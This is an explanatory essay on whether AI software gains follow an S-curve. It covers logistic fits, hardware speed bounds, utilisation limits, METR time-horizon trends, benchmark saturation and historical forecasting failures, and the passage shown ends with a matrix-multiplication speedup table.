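# Diminishing Returns in AI Software Optimisation and the S-Curve Model

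## What an S-curve is and how gains in AI software are measured

AI software optimisation means making artificial intelligence systems cheaper, faster or more capable by changing their programs, training methods and data, but not the chips they run on. A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which a developer tunes by running a training program over trillions of tokens (short pieces of text, often a word or part of one). The finished model produces text one token at a time. Training and use both consist mostly of multiplying and adding decimal numbers on graphics processors (GPUs). Each multiplication or addition is a FLOP, and a chip's speed in FLOP/s is the number it can do each second.

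Some optimisation improves how software uses the chip. An engineer might rewrite a kernel, a small program that carries out one operation on a GPU, so that the chip spends less time waiting. Other work changes the method, as when a researcher finds a way to train a model to the same ability with half the arithmetic. Both kinds of work have produced large gains, and people disagree about how long that can continue. Those who expect the gains to run out often appeal to the S-curve, in which growth starts slowly, speeds up, then slows again as it nears a ceiling.

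### The logistic function

Forecasters usually model an S-curve with the logistic function:

f(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t0)))

Here f(t) is performance at time t, and L is the ceiling, in the same units. The midpoint, t0, is when performance reaches half of L and the curve climbs fastest. The growth rate, k, sets how steep the climb is.

Long before the midpoint, the curve is almost exactly an exponential that doubles every 0.69/k years. Its proportional growth rate is k × (1 − f/L), where f is the technology's current level and L is its ceiling. The rate is therefore 90% of its original value when the technology is at a tenth of its ceiling, 50% at half, and 10% at nine tenths.

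A technology's ceiling is hard to estimate from its early growth. For example, two technologies might both score 1 today and start out doubling every year, but one has a ceiling of 100 and the other a ceiling of 10,000. After three years they would score about 7.5 and 8.0, a gap that ordinary measurement error could hide. After ten years they would score 91 and 929.

Technology researchers borrowed the curve from biology, where it had long been used to model populations and bacteria. Fisher and Pry (1971), in *A simple substitution model of technological change*, applied it to new products displacing old ones, such as margarine displacing butter. They assumed that the proportional growth rate of the new product's market share depends on how much of the old product remains to be displaced. This assumption gives the logistic function with L set at 100%.

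The fit was remarkably good. *The Dynamics of Energy Systems and the Logistic Substitution Model* (Peterka and Fleck, 1978) reviewed the 17 substitutions that Fisher and Pry had plotted. For each one, Fisher and Pry had calculated a takeover time, the number of years a new product needs to go from 10% of the market to 90% (about 4.4/k in the notation above). These times ranged from 58 years for synthetic rubber to a little over 8 for detergents in Japan. The main outliers came from rubber during the Second World War, when a large wartime effort pushed synthetic rubber.

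This record is harder to apply elsewhere because it concerns market shares. A market share cannot pass 100%, so Fisher and Pry knew their ceiling before they looked at any data. Peterka and Fleck also stressed that the regularity was in market shares and that total production was much less orderly. According to the introduction to their volume, one of its two explanations of the curve has a further weakness, because the critical parameters "have to be measured post hoc".

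Richard Foster, a management consultant at McKinsey, applied the S-curve to technological performance in his 1986 book *Innovation: The Attacker's Advantage*. He plotted a technology's performance against the research effort spent on it. Early effort yields small gains, later effort yields larger ones, and gains shrink again as the technology approaches a physical limit. He argued that firms fail when they keep investing in an old technology on the flat part of its curve while a rival starts developing a new one.

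Foster's version no longer fixes the ceiling, L, at 100%, so the analyst has to work it out from physics or guess it. It also replaces time with effort. Suppose performance grows only as the square root of effort, so that returns diminish. If research spending quadruples every year, performance still doubles every year, and a chart against time shows exponential growth with no sign of diminishing returns. That growth would slow once spending stopped quadrupling.

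The logistic function is one of several S-curves. It is symmetrical about its midpoint, as *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) notes in a review of extrapolation methods, whereas the Gompertz curve, its main competitor, reaches its fastest growth earlier and levels off more slowly. If growth peaks at a performance of 100, a logistic curve puts the ceiling at 200 and a Gompertz curve puts it at about 272.

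### Diminishing returns, ceilings and near ceilings

People who say that a technology is "on an S-curve" may mean that returns are diminishing, that a ceiling exists, or that the ceiling is near. These claims are different, but people often cite evidence for one as evidence for another.

Returns diminish when each further unit of effort buys a smaller gain. They can diminish indefinitely without reaching a ceiling. The standard example is the experience curve, also called Wright's law, under which the cost of a product falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. If that percentage is 20, the cost falls by a fifth between 100 and 200 units, and by another fifth between one million and two million, though the second fall takes ten thousand times as much production as the first.

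Growth nearly always has a ceiling, since no physical process grows forever, but knowing this is rarely useful by itself. A ceiling doesn't even imply that returns have begun to diminish, because growth on a logistic curve speeds up in absolute terms until the midpoint.

Forecasters need to know roughly where a ceiling is before they can say it is near. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a blog essay about AI forecasts ("sigmoid" is another word for an S-curve), uses the airspeed record as its example. A good engineer could have calculated that ramjets, the last type of engine to hold the record, top out at around 3,500 km/h, and a good economist could have predicted that no country would pay for something faster. Those two facts would have justified forecasting a plateau. Without them, a forecaster would have had only the shape of the curve so far, and forecasters who rely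 on shape alone have often predicted a plateau too early.

The limit on gains in AI software can be calculated in some cases but not in others. Manufacturers publish a chip's peak speed, so we can calculate how much faster a given calculation could run on it. Nobody knows how to calculate the least computing that could ever train a capable model.

### How S-curves add up to an exponential

A plateau in one method need not mean a plateau in the technology. Suppose engineers introduce a new method every three years, each with a performance ceiling ten times higher than the last. Each method flattens out within a few years, yet the best available performance keeps rising tenfold every three years. On a logarithmic chart, this progress looks like a slightly wavy straight line.

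The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil described computing hardware as a "cascade" of S-curves in Edge's *ONE HALF AN ARGUMENT*. He argued that each curve levels off as engineers exhaust the potential of one paradigm, and that the shift to another keeps overall growth exponential. Similarly, *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) reports that S-curves have sometimes described single components or product generations, while exponentials describe whole fields of technology over the long term. One of its examples is photolithography, the use of light to print circuits on chips, where an apparent flattening in performance did not last.

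Airspeed is an example of how a cascade of S-curves ends. The record rose with each of three or four generations of engine, from propellers to ramjets, then stopped rising when nobody funded the next one.

The effects of AI software improvements multiply, so a kernel that doubles speed and a training method that halves the arithmetic together give a factor of four. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) proves a theorem for this case, using the product of a fixed number of logistic curves with evenly spaced midpoints. Before the first midpoint, all the curves are rising and the product grows exponentially. As each midpoint passes, one curve levels off and the product's growth rate falls. With three curves, the rate is about 3 units, then 2, then 1. After the last midpoint it is roughly zero, and the product is between a quarter of its maximum and its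 maximum.

A stack of S-curves stays exponential only while new ones keep arriving. Ge and colleagues conclude that the same is true of AI, where exponential progress will end if breakthroughs stop. Nobody can use their theorem to predict whether breakthroughs will stop, or tell from the combined curve alone whether another method is coming. Forecasting either continued exponential growth or a plateau therefore means guessing whether researchers will keep finding new methods at the old rate.

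### Running the same calculation faster, or needing less of it

The time a training run takes depends on four numbers:

time = FLOP the method needs / (number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × share of the peak in use)

Suppose a method needs 10^25 FLOP and a developer has 10,000 Nvidia B200 chips, each with a peak of 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP/s. If the run uses 40% of that peak, it takes about 13 days.

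Execution gains raise the share of the chip's peak speed that is used, so the same calculation wastes less time. That share cannot exceed 100%, and at 100% the run in the example would still take about 5 days. Algorithmic gains reduce the amount of arithmetic the run needs. A method that needs half the arithmetic cuts the run from 13 days to about six and a half, even if the chips run no more efficiently, and another halving cuts it to a little over three. The arithmetic cannot fall to zero, so some minimum exists, but no known law sets it, and nobody knows whether it is a tenth of what current methods need or a millionth.

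Some techniques, such as quantisation, fall between the two. Quantisation means storing or computing numbers with fewer bits, which leaves the overall structure of the calculation much the same but makes each number less exact. It also raises the peak speed, because chips such as the B200 can perform more operations per second on shorter numbers. A ceiling on execution therefore applies only to a given chip and number format.

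Researchers sum up algorithmic gains with a quantity called effective compute. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, defines it in its newsletter as the gain in computing efficiency multiplied by the compute used in training. If this year's methods reach a given capability with a tenth of the FLOP that an older baseline needed, a run of 10^25 FLOP today has an effective compute of 10^26 relative to that baseline. Epoch AI uses "software progress" to mean the yearly fall in the FLOP needed for a fixed capability. The newsletter's best guess is about tenfold a year, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold.

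The "software" in this definition includes data. In distillation, for example, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early case that Epoch AI describes, kept 97% of the capabilities of the larger language model BERT while using 3% of BERT's training compute. That is a more than thirtyfold reduction, but it excludes the compute needed to train BERT first.

Effective compute treats an efficiency gain as a fixed multiplier, the same for a small training run as for a huge one. Epoch AI points out that some improvements help more as the run grows, and for those, a multiplier measured on small runs tells us little about large ones. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) considers the possibility that each equal step in capability requires multiplying effective compute by a constant factor, in which case exponential growth in effective compute yields only linear growth in capability.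 It adds that AI systems able to speed up AI research could make growth faster, until frictions slow it and produce an S-curve. The paper says it is unknown where those frictions would begin.

### The speed-of-light bound

For execution gains the ceiling is a matter of division. A GPU does two things at once: it fetches numbers from its memory and it does arithmetic on them. Neither can go faster than the hardware allows, so the shortest possible time for a job is the larger of two quantities:

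FLOP in the job / peak FLOP/s, and bytes to move / memory bandwidth

Engineers call this the speed-of-light bound or, from the shape of its graph, the roofline. The B200's peak is 2,250 trillion FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers, according to chip-industry analysts SemiAnalysis. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* give a memory speed of 64 terabytes per second for a server with eight of the chips, which is 8 terabytes (8 trillion bytes) per second for each chip. Dividing the chip's peak FLOP/s by its memory speed gives about 280 FLOP per byte. A job that does fewer operations than this on each byte it fetches is memory-bound, because it finishes its arithmetic early and waits for memory. A job that does more is compute-bound, because arithmetic is the limit.

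A job's arithmetic intensity is its ratio of FLOP to bytes. The threshold varies less between chips than one might expect. *GPUs for LLMs* gives about 295 for the H100, the B200's predecessor, and JAX's *All About Rooflines* gives 240 for the Google chip it uses as an example.

Intensity can vary widely between jobs. The dot product, which multiplies two lists of N numbers pairwise and sums the results, takes about 2N operations. With 16-bit numbers it has to fetch 4N bytes, so its intensity is about half a FLOP per byte. A B200 running only these dot products could reach at most 4 trillion FLOP/s, less than 0.2% of its peak, no matter how well the code was optimised.

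Language models spend most of their time on the other job, multiplying a large table of parameters by the data for a batch of tokens. Each 16-bit parameter takes up two bytes and is used for one multiplication and one addition per token. If the parameters make up nearly all the memory traffic, the intensity equals the number of tokens in the batch. The B200 therefore needs to process about 280 tokens at a time before its arithmetic units become the limit. Training uses far larger batches than that, but a model writing a reply to a single user processes only one token at a time.

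Real code can get close to the bound. In *Getting Memory-bound Kernels to Speed-of-Light*, Guo, Zadouri and Dao describe a kernel they wrote for softmax, an operation that turns a list of scores into proportions. On an H100, it moved 3.01 terabytes per second, 89.7% of what the memory can deliver. Softmax could therefore run at most about 11% faster on that chip.

Guo and colleagues compared their code with the code that PyTorch, a standard AI programming library, generates automatically. The automatic version also kept the memory busy, but it read the input twice where theirs read it once, so it did useful work at only two thirds of their rate. A chip can run at full speed and still be well short of the bound if some of its work is unnecessary.

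The bound can also be too high. SemiAnalysis calculates it for GLM-5, a large language model, serving one user on an eight-chip B200 server. Each new token requires reading about 21 gigabytes of parameters, so 64 terabytes per second of bandwidth would allow up to 3,047 tokens per second. Real servers are much slower because the model runs as a long series of separate kernels, and the delays in starting and coordinating them take far more time than the bandwidth figure allows for.

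In *SOL-ExecBench*, Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) point out that the simple roofline can greatly overstate the achievable speed. It assumes that the chip fetches each number from main memory only once, but the fast memory next to the arithmetic units is small, so some operations have to fetch the same data again. Lin and colleagues, who work at Nvidia, built a tool that computes tighter bounds and applied it to 235 kernels taken from real AI models. They score a kernel by how much of the gap between a baseline and the bound it closes, with 0.5 for matching the baseline and 1 for reaching the bound. An AI agent they used to optimise the kernels reached a median score of 0.732.

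### Utilisation of whole systems, and Amdahl's law

A bound for one kernel is of little use for judging a training run that combines thousands of kernels across thousands of chips. For whole runs, engineers use model FLOP utilisation (MFU), the share of the chips' peak arithmetic rate that goes into the calculations the model strictly needs. Lambda, a company that rents out GPUs, describes the usual calculation, which multiplies the FLOP needed per token by the tokens processed per second, then divides by the peak FLOP/s on the chip's data sheet.

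The model's design determines the FLOP per token. An ordinary model needs about six per parameter, two to run the model forwards and four to work out how to adjust it, plus a term for attention (the operation that relates each token to earlier ones) that grows with the length of the text. Leaving attention aside, a model with 70 billion parameters needs about 420 billion FLOP per token. If each B200 in the cluster processes 2,140 tokens per second, it performs 900 trillion useful FLOP/s out of a possible 2,250 trillion, an MFU of 40%.

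That figure is typical. Lambda puts utilisation in large language-model training runs at between 35% and 45%. Since utilisation cannot pass 100%, better execution on the same chips in the same number format can speed up a run at 40% by at most a factor of 1/0.4, or 2.5. The limit is 2.9 at 35% and 2.2 at 45%. Epoch AI guesses that the computing needed falls tenfold each year. At that pace, perfect execution of today's training methods, which nobody expects to achieve, would equal less than half a year of algorithmic progress.

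MFU is a poor guide to how much improvement is still possible when memory bandwidth is the bottleneck. If the model is writing for a single user, with 16-bit parameters and an intensity of one FLOP per byte, memory bandwidth holds its MFU below 0.36% on a B200. An engineer who measured 0.3% and divided one by it would conclude that a 333-fold gain was possible, but the roofline allows a gain of only about 1.2-fold. A larger gain would require changing the workload, for instance by serving many users in one batch so that each parameter is used in more calculations every time it is fetched.

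Engineers rarely speed up a whole system at once. They improve one part of it, and the benefit to the whole then follows a rule that Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, put forward in 1967 in an argument about parallel processors. If a part takes up a fraction p of the total time and an engineer makes it s times faster, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If attention takes 30 of every 100 seconds in a training run, doubling its speed saves 15 seconds and makes the run 18% faster. A second doubling saves 7.5 of the remaining 85 seconds, a gain of 10%, and a third adds 5%. Even if attention took no time, the run would be only 1.43 times as fast as at the start, because the other 70 seconds would remain. Gains to the whole run therefore shrink until someone speeds up the rest of it, even if the three ideas were equally good and the attention kernel is still far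 from the maximum speed the hardware allows.

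## How S-curve forecasts have fared, from disk drives to AI benchmarks

Foster told managers to leave a technology once its S-curve flattens. This requires them to recognise the flattening as it happens, and the history of disk drives suggests that even the engineers who build a product find this hard.

### Disk drives, printers and monitors

Clayton Christensen, a Harvard business scholar, tested the idea in a two-part study published in 1992, *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S-Curve*. He traced which components disk drive firms used, when they changed them, and how many bits their drives could store per square inch. A drive reads and writes data with a small magnetic head that sits just above a spinning disk. Manufacturers ground early heads from ferrite, an iron-based ceramic, and finer heads could write smaller bits. During the 1970s, engineers at several firms came to believe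 that ferrite was near its limit. The alternative was the thin-film head, made in much the same way as a computer chip.

IBM was the first disk-drive maker to switch from ferrite heads, in 1979. Hitachi and Fujitsu kept using ferrite and eventually reached several times the recording density IBM had reached when it switched. Christensen found S-curves in the performance of components, but they flattened at different levels in different firms. He suggested that forecasting a plateau may help cause it, because a firm that expects a technology to stall stops investing in it. Firms that switched early to new components gained no strategic advantage over firms that kept improving the old ones.

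The engineers who expected ferrite to reach a limit were right, but they misjudged where it was. The whole industry eventually replaced ferrite. Christensen still thought the S-curve usefully described how one technology replaces another across an industry, but he objected to a single firm using it to plan.

Sood and Tellis took up the same worry in a 2004 working paper, *The S-Curve of Technological Evolution: Strategic Law or Self-Fulfilling Prophecy?*, using performance data on 23 technologies. In 2005 the two marketing researchers followed it with an article in the *Journal of Marketing* on 14 technologies from four markets: computer memory, monitors, printers and data transfer. They tracked a standard measure of each technology's performance over its history, such as a printer's resolution, and checked whether a single S-curve described it.

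Most of the 14 technologies did not follow an S-curve. Performance typically stayed flat for years, jumped, then flattened again. A forecaster who fitted an S-curve during a flat stretch would have reported a ceiling, and a firm that believed the forecast might have quit just before the next jump. Sood and Tellis also complained that much of the earlier evidence was circular because it defined a technology in ways that already assumed an S-shaped path.

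### How much of the curve a forecaster needs to see

Early growth reveals little about a ceiling, even when it really is logistic. Two curves with the same growth rate, k = 1, show how long the uncertainty lasts:

100 / (1 + e^(−t)) and 1000 / (1 + 10e^(−t))

The first has a ceiling of 100 and the second a ceiling of 1,000.

| t | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 1,000 | Second is higher by |
|---|---|---|---|
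| −4 | 1.80 | 1.83 | 1.6% |
| −2 | 11.9 | 13.4 | 12% |
| 0 | 50.0 | 90.9 | 82% |
| 2 | 88.1 | 424.9 | 382% |

Between t = −4 and t = −2, performance grows more than sixfold on either curve, but a 10% measurement error would hide most of the difference between them. The difference becomes obvious only when the first curve is near its midpoint.

How far along must the data go? Debecker and Modis (1994), in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, answered by brute force. They ran some 35,000 logistic fits on simulated data, varying the measurement error and the share of the curve that the data covered. Their rule of thumb is that if the data cover at least half of the curve, and each point is accurate to within 10%, the estimated ceiling will be off by less than 20%, with 90% confidence. (Modis later gave the confidence level as 95%.)

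The rule requires that the data cover half of the curve, which nobody can check without already knowing the ceiling. It also assumes that the process is logistic, as it was in the simulations, but a real technology may not follow a logistic curve.

Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, adds that the errors tend to be underestimates. After fitting between 15,000 and 20,000 S-curves to historical data, he reports that every fitting program is biased towards a low ceiling. The fitted curve flattens as early and as low as the procedure allows, and noisier data make the bias worse. He compensates by running several fits that weight the data differently and keeping the one with the highest ceiling. Even so, his forecast for the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later, though he points out that this was within the expected error.

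A close fit to past data does not guarantee an accurate forecast. *Asymptotic estimates of SARS-CoV-2 infection counts and their sensitivity to stochastic perturbation* describes logistic fits to French COVID-19 data from 4 to 20 March 2020. Every fit had an R² above 0.99, so the curve accounted for over 99% of the variation in the data. The forecasts still depended heavily on the last data point, and removing the most recent days changed them more than removing the earliest ones. Epidemics are a favourable case for S-curve forecasting, because they are known to level off as the virus runs out of people to infect.

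Modis similarly wants a "species" that multiplies and a limited resource that it competes for before he fits a curve. Failing that, he accepts a good fit to a large section of an S-curve as an argument in itself. AI forecasters have had to rely mostly on this weaker argument.

### METR's time horizon

The best-known chart of AI progress comes from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems. The chart plots each model's time horizon, the length of task it completes in half of its attempts. Length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled human, not the AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes the procedure and reanalyses the results for 228 software tasks and 26 AI systems.

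METR first recruits software engineers to attempt each task, typically about four times in all, and averages the times of the successful attempts. For 29% of the tasks this did not produce a usable figure, so METR used an expert's value. It then runs each model on each task several times and records how often the model succeeds. Success becomes rarer as tasks get longer, and METR fits that decline with a logistic function:

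log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log2(t)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a human t minutes, α reflects the model's ability, and β sets how quickly success falls off. At the 50% horizon the left side is zero, so t = 2^(α/β). A higher success threshold gives a shorter horizon. If β is 0.6, for example, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time is about a fifth of its 50% horizon. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, has an estimated 50% horizon of 4 minutes.

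This logistic function relates success to task length for one model, so it does not determine the trend in horizons across successive models. A commenter on *how to game the metr plot*, a critical blog post, notes that many other curves fit the success rates about as well and still produce an exponential trend in the horizons.

METR originally reported that horizons had doubled every seven months since 2019, growing a little over threefold a year. It predicted that within five years AI would automate many software tasks that take humans a month. Growth then sped up to about tenfold a year by January 2026, according to *METR Time Horizons*, a post on METR's update that month.

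METR had assumed that each doubling of a task's length adds the same amount of difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the difficulty of each length from the data, and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult than 2-minute ones. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. This unevenness may account for some changes of pace on the chart. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend itself.

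The choice of threshold can matter even more. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* uses METR's data to find the longest task on which a model is still more reliable than the human engineers. By that measure, horizons doubled every 1.9 months, or grew roughly eightyfold a year. Over the same period, the 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months, which is less than fourfold growth a year.

### Logistic fits to the time horizon

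In February 2026, Ge and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania fitted a logistic curve to the time horizons of the 15 leading models in METR's data, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. They placed the curve's midpoint at 6 June 2025, which would mean growth has been slowing since then. METR's own logistic fit had placed it far in the future.

The curve fitted closely, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340 for METR's exponential. But Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two figures are not directly comparable, because they minimised squared error in the horizon itself, while METR fitted the logarithm of the horizon. In their fit, a 10-minute miss on a two-hour horizon adds a hundred times as much squared error as a 1-minute miss on a four-minute horizon, though it is smaller in percentage terms. The logistic fit therefore depended mostly on the last few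 models, whose horizons happened to rise in a fairly straight line.

Their other analysis treats a model's horizon as the product of two logistic curves, one for its basic ability and one for reasoning, the step-by-step working that developers began training models to do with OpenAI's o1 in September 2024. It puts the midpoint for basic ability in November 2024 and for reasoning in June 2026. Both analyses use the same test results, but this one places the last turning point four months after the paper, while the other places it eight months before.

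Later measurements went against the simple logistic curve. METR had measured o3, released in April 2025, at about an hour and a half, and GPT-5, released that August, at about two and a quarter hours. A logistic curve's midpoint is at half its ceiling, so a midpoint between those releases implies a ceiling between 3 and 4.6 hours. *how to game the metr plot* reports that Claude Opus 4.5, which is newer than the models in the fit, came out at 4 hours 49 minutes.

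That alone is a weak refutation, because the 95% confidence interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. But Astral Codex Ten shows that the next model released after the analysis also departed from the fitted curve, and ranks the paper first in a list of forecasts that predicted a plateau too early.

Ge and colleagues wrote that they were not offering a rigorous forecast, that continued exponential growth was plausible, and that the data alone could not rule out either path. A version of their paper for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, has a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. Their original point about fragility has held up much better than the new title's claim. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four plausible growth curves to METR's updated data and finds that all four predict the existing results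 about equally well but differ strongly in their forecasts.

A forecaster can also predict a slowdown from its cause. *METR Time Horizons* attributes much of the recent rapid growth to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. Developers could expand this training very quickly while it took up a small part of their computing budgets, but once it takes up a large part, it can grow only about as fast as the budgets themselves. The post therefore predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. That forecast could be wrong, but anyone can check it before growth slows by looking at how developers divide their computing budgets.

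METR's chart, which ended with Claude Mythos in May 2026, can no longer settle the matter. METR (2026) had warned in January that its enlarged set of tasks contained relatively few that the newest models could not do, and that it was working to raise the upper limit of what it could measure. When a model can do nearly everything on a test, its estimated horizon depends on a handful of the hardest tasks and becomes very uncertain.

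### Why a capped score bends

Most benchmarks report the percentage of questions a model gets right. This score has to flatten as it nears 100%, even if models keep improving as fast as ever.

Suppose that all the questions on a test are equally hard, and that the odds of a model answering one correctly triple every year. If the odds start at 1 to 9, the score is 10%. A year later the odds are 1 to 3 and the score is 25%. Over the next four years, the score rises to 50%, 75%, 90% and 96%. The scores follow an S-curve, with yearly gains of 15, 25, 25, 15 and 6 points, even though the odds grow at a constant rate.

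If the same models took a harder test, on which their odds of success were 81 times lower, they would score only 10% on it in the year they reached 90% on the first. Their steepest gains on the harder test would still be ahead. The midpoint of each curve shows when the models' ability matched that test's difficulty, which isn't evidence that AI itself is approaching a limit.

This complicates an argument in *Large language models are not improving exponentially*, a sceptical blog post. The post criticises Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, for describing several benchmark charts as exponential while conceding elsewhere that the improvement was technically "logistic". The post is right that these are very different kinds of growth, and that a score capped at 100% cannot grow exponentially for long. But the cap would produce a logistic curve whether or not ability was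 levelling off, so the curve's shape isn't evidence of a plateau in ability either.

The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids the cap by combining many benchmarks. It estimates the difficulty of the tests and the ability of the models together, using a statistical method that Nguyen and Fithian class with the one behind the time horizon. As models near full marks on easy tests, harder tests can measure further progress. However, the index's points have no everyday meaning, unlike the time horizon's minutes of human work.

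In a September 2026 data insight, Epoch AI reported that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Its newsletter of 11 November 2026 reported a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which was above that trend and up from 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. At the earlier rate, a five-point gain would have taken about four months.

A technology well past the midpoint of its S-curve should be falling below its old trend, but this one set a record above it. A single score is weak evidence of either acceleration or a plateau. Some forecasters had dated a slowdown to mid-2025, but almost eighteen months later it was not visible in the index.

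### An S-curve forecast from 2023

Brian Chau's 2023 essay on diminishing returns in machine learning is a useful test because it argued from causes and enough time has passed to judge part of it. When Chau wrote it, GPT-4 was OpenAI's latest model. He predicted that the methods behind recent progress would follow "a peaking S-curve", and that they had already stagnated or would within ten years. He concluded that AI progress in general was slowing or close to slowing, that economists should assume capabilities close to those of the time, and that the chance of artificial general intelligence by 2043 was below 5%.

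Much of the essay is about parallelisation, or splitting a calculation across many processors. Chau argued that it had mostly been limited by engineers' skill and would soon be limited by money. He quoted an estimate from SemiAnalysis that training a model with one trillion parameters would cost about $300 million, while training one with ten trillion would cost about $30 billion, a hundred times as much.

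He also argued that engineers had used up the easy gains from kernels. Replacing automatically generated code with code written for the chip had brought a huge one-time improvement. After that, the difference between a good engineer's kernel and a junior engineer's was tiny by comparison.

The ten-year and 2043 deadlines have not yet passed, but the near-term claim has failed. The length of tasks a model can complete, as measured by METR, rose about seventyfold between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, in under three years.

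The argument about kernels is stronger because a chip has a peak speed and each kernel can only get so close to it. The mistake was to infer a limit on AI as a whole from limits on particular methods. Chau acknowledged that new growth in one area sometimes offsets a slowdown in another, but thought this unlikely here. Ge and colleagues, who do not favour exponential forecasts, credit much of the later growth to reasoning, which developers began to train for on a large scale only after Chau wrote. His cost figures may have been reasonable for the method he was pricing, but he could not use them to predict the next one.

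### How long should an unexplained trend last?

Astral Codex Ten proposed in May 2026 that forecasters who cannot identify a ceiling should default to Lindy's law. Under this rule, they would expect a process that nobody understands to continue for about as long as it has already lasted.

The reasoning starts from the assumption that we are looking at the trend from a random point in its life. There is then a 50% chance that we are in the first half, in which case more time remains than has passed. More generally, for a trend that has lasted T years, the chance that it lasts at least another s years is

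T / (T + s)

The essay dates the period of rapid AI progress from 2019, so T is seven years. The median forecast is that the trend will last another seven years, and the chance that it lasts at least two more is 7/9, or 78%.

Astral Codex Ten presents this as a fallback for people who reject detailed models of AI progress. On this view, anyone who expects an earlier end should explain what they know that justifies it. The essay supports this with cases where forecasters predicted a plateau too early. United Nations demographers repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates would soon level off, and energy forecasters repeatedly predicted the same for solar power installations, but both trends continued. These examples show that the mistake is common but not how common, because they were chosen as failures, and the essay's own airspeed example did end in a plateau.

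The formula is also very imprecise, with a 90% range from about four months to 133 years around its median of seven years. The answer depends on which trend one picks, too. The faster growth in METR's horizons began around 2024, so T for that trend is about two years, and the chance that it ends within another two is 50%. Someone could apply Lindy's law correctly to both the longer trend and this one, and expect AI to keep improving until 2033 but the recent pace to last only until 2028.

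The assumption that we are observing the trend at a random point in its life is also questionable, because people pay most attention to a trend once it has become large, which may be late. Analysts also know roughly what data centres cost and how quickly companies can build them, and that knowledge should count for more than the trend's age. They know much less about whether researchers will keep finding new methods, so Lindy's law is most useful for that part of the forecast.

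### Benchmarks and work inside AI companies

The Lindy argument assumes that the charts show the trend correctly, which the writer Ramez Naam disputes. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the charts with figures that OpenAI and Google have released on how well AI does real work inside the companies.

METR's chart had ended by then, so Naam used estimates that convert a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index into a METR-style horizon. For the same models, at the stricter threshold of 80% success, these benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid progress towards superhuman AI, implied horizons more than 110 times as long as either.

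The benchmark-based estimate for the best models as of 1 September 2026 was 26.7 hours. Naam says this is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate and 177 times Google's, so those estimates are about 12 and 9 minutes of human work.

He blames the way benchmarks are built. Computer-marked tests need tasks with a clear right answer, and such tasks leave out much of what makes ordinary work difficult, such as vague instructions and changing goals. He credits METR with recognising the problem and trying to fix it.

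Part of the gap may arise because some of the tasks people give an AI at work are impossible, which is one of the objections Naam lists. An 80% threshold is extremely sensitive to this. If a tenth of all tasks are impossible, a model has to complete 89% of the rest to reach 80% overall. Using the METR formula with β at 0.6, that alone would cut its 80% horizon by a factor of about 2.2. If 19% were impossible, the horizon would fall by a factor of about 32, close to the 33-fold gap Naam found for OpenAI. Impossible tasks could therefore explain a gap of that size even if benchmarks don't exaggerate AI's ability. At 20%, no model could reach the threshold, however capable.

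Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than either *AI 2027* or the extrapolated METR trend would predict. Impossible tasks do not so easily explain this slower growth. If a constant share of tasks were impossible, the real-work horizon would be shorter than the benchmark horizon by a constant factor, and both would grow at the same rate. A widening gap suggests that progress on benchmarks carries over only partly to office work, or that people give better models messier jobs.

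The comparison covers only four months at one company and uses a converted index score in place of METR measurements that no longer exist. Naam himself lists two more objections, that the index may be the wrong measure and that Anthropic, which has published less, may be far ahead. Slower growth also doesn't imply an S-curve, since an internal horizon that doubled once a year would fall further behind the benchmarks every month while still growing exponentially.

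## Older software: matrix multiplication, linear programming and spanning trees

The record of progress in AI is short, and nobody has proved where most of its limits are. Programmers have been speeding up some other tasks for fifty years or more, and mathematicians have proved limits on how fast a few of them can be done. One of those few is matrix multiplication, which takes up most of a language model's computing.

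### One multiplication, from Python to tuned code

In *There's Plenty of Room at the Top*, a 2020 article in *Science*, the MIT computer scientist Charles Leiserson and colleagues argued that more of computing's gains would have to come from software as chips stopped shrinking. Their main example was multiplying two large matrices (tables of numbers). They made this about 60,000 times faster than in plain Python, reaching about 41% of the chip's peak speed.

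MIT course slides go through a similar exercise in smaller steps. The matrices have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, so the schoolbook method needs about 137 billion FLOP.

| Version | Time (seconds) | Faster than the last by | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,041.67 | | 0.001% |
| Java | 2,387.32 | 8.8× | 0.007% |
| C | 1,155.77 | 2.1× | 0.014% |
| Loops reordered | 177.68 | 6.5× | 0.09% |
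| Compiler optimisation on | 54.63 | 3.3× | 0.3% |
| Loops in parallel | 3.04 | 18× | 5.4% |
| Parallel divide-and-conquer | 1.30 | 2.3× | 12.6% |
| Automatic vector instructions | 0.70 | 1.9× | 23.5% |
| Hand-written vector instructions | 0.39 | 1.8× | 41.7% |

(The slides print 1.4 for the divide-and-conquer step, but their own running times give 2.3.)

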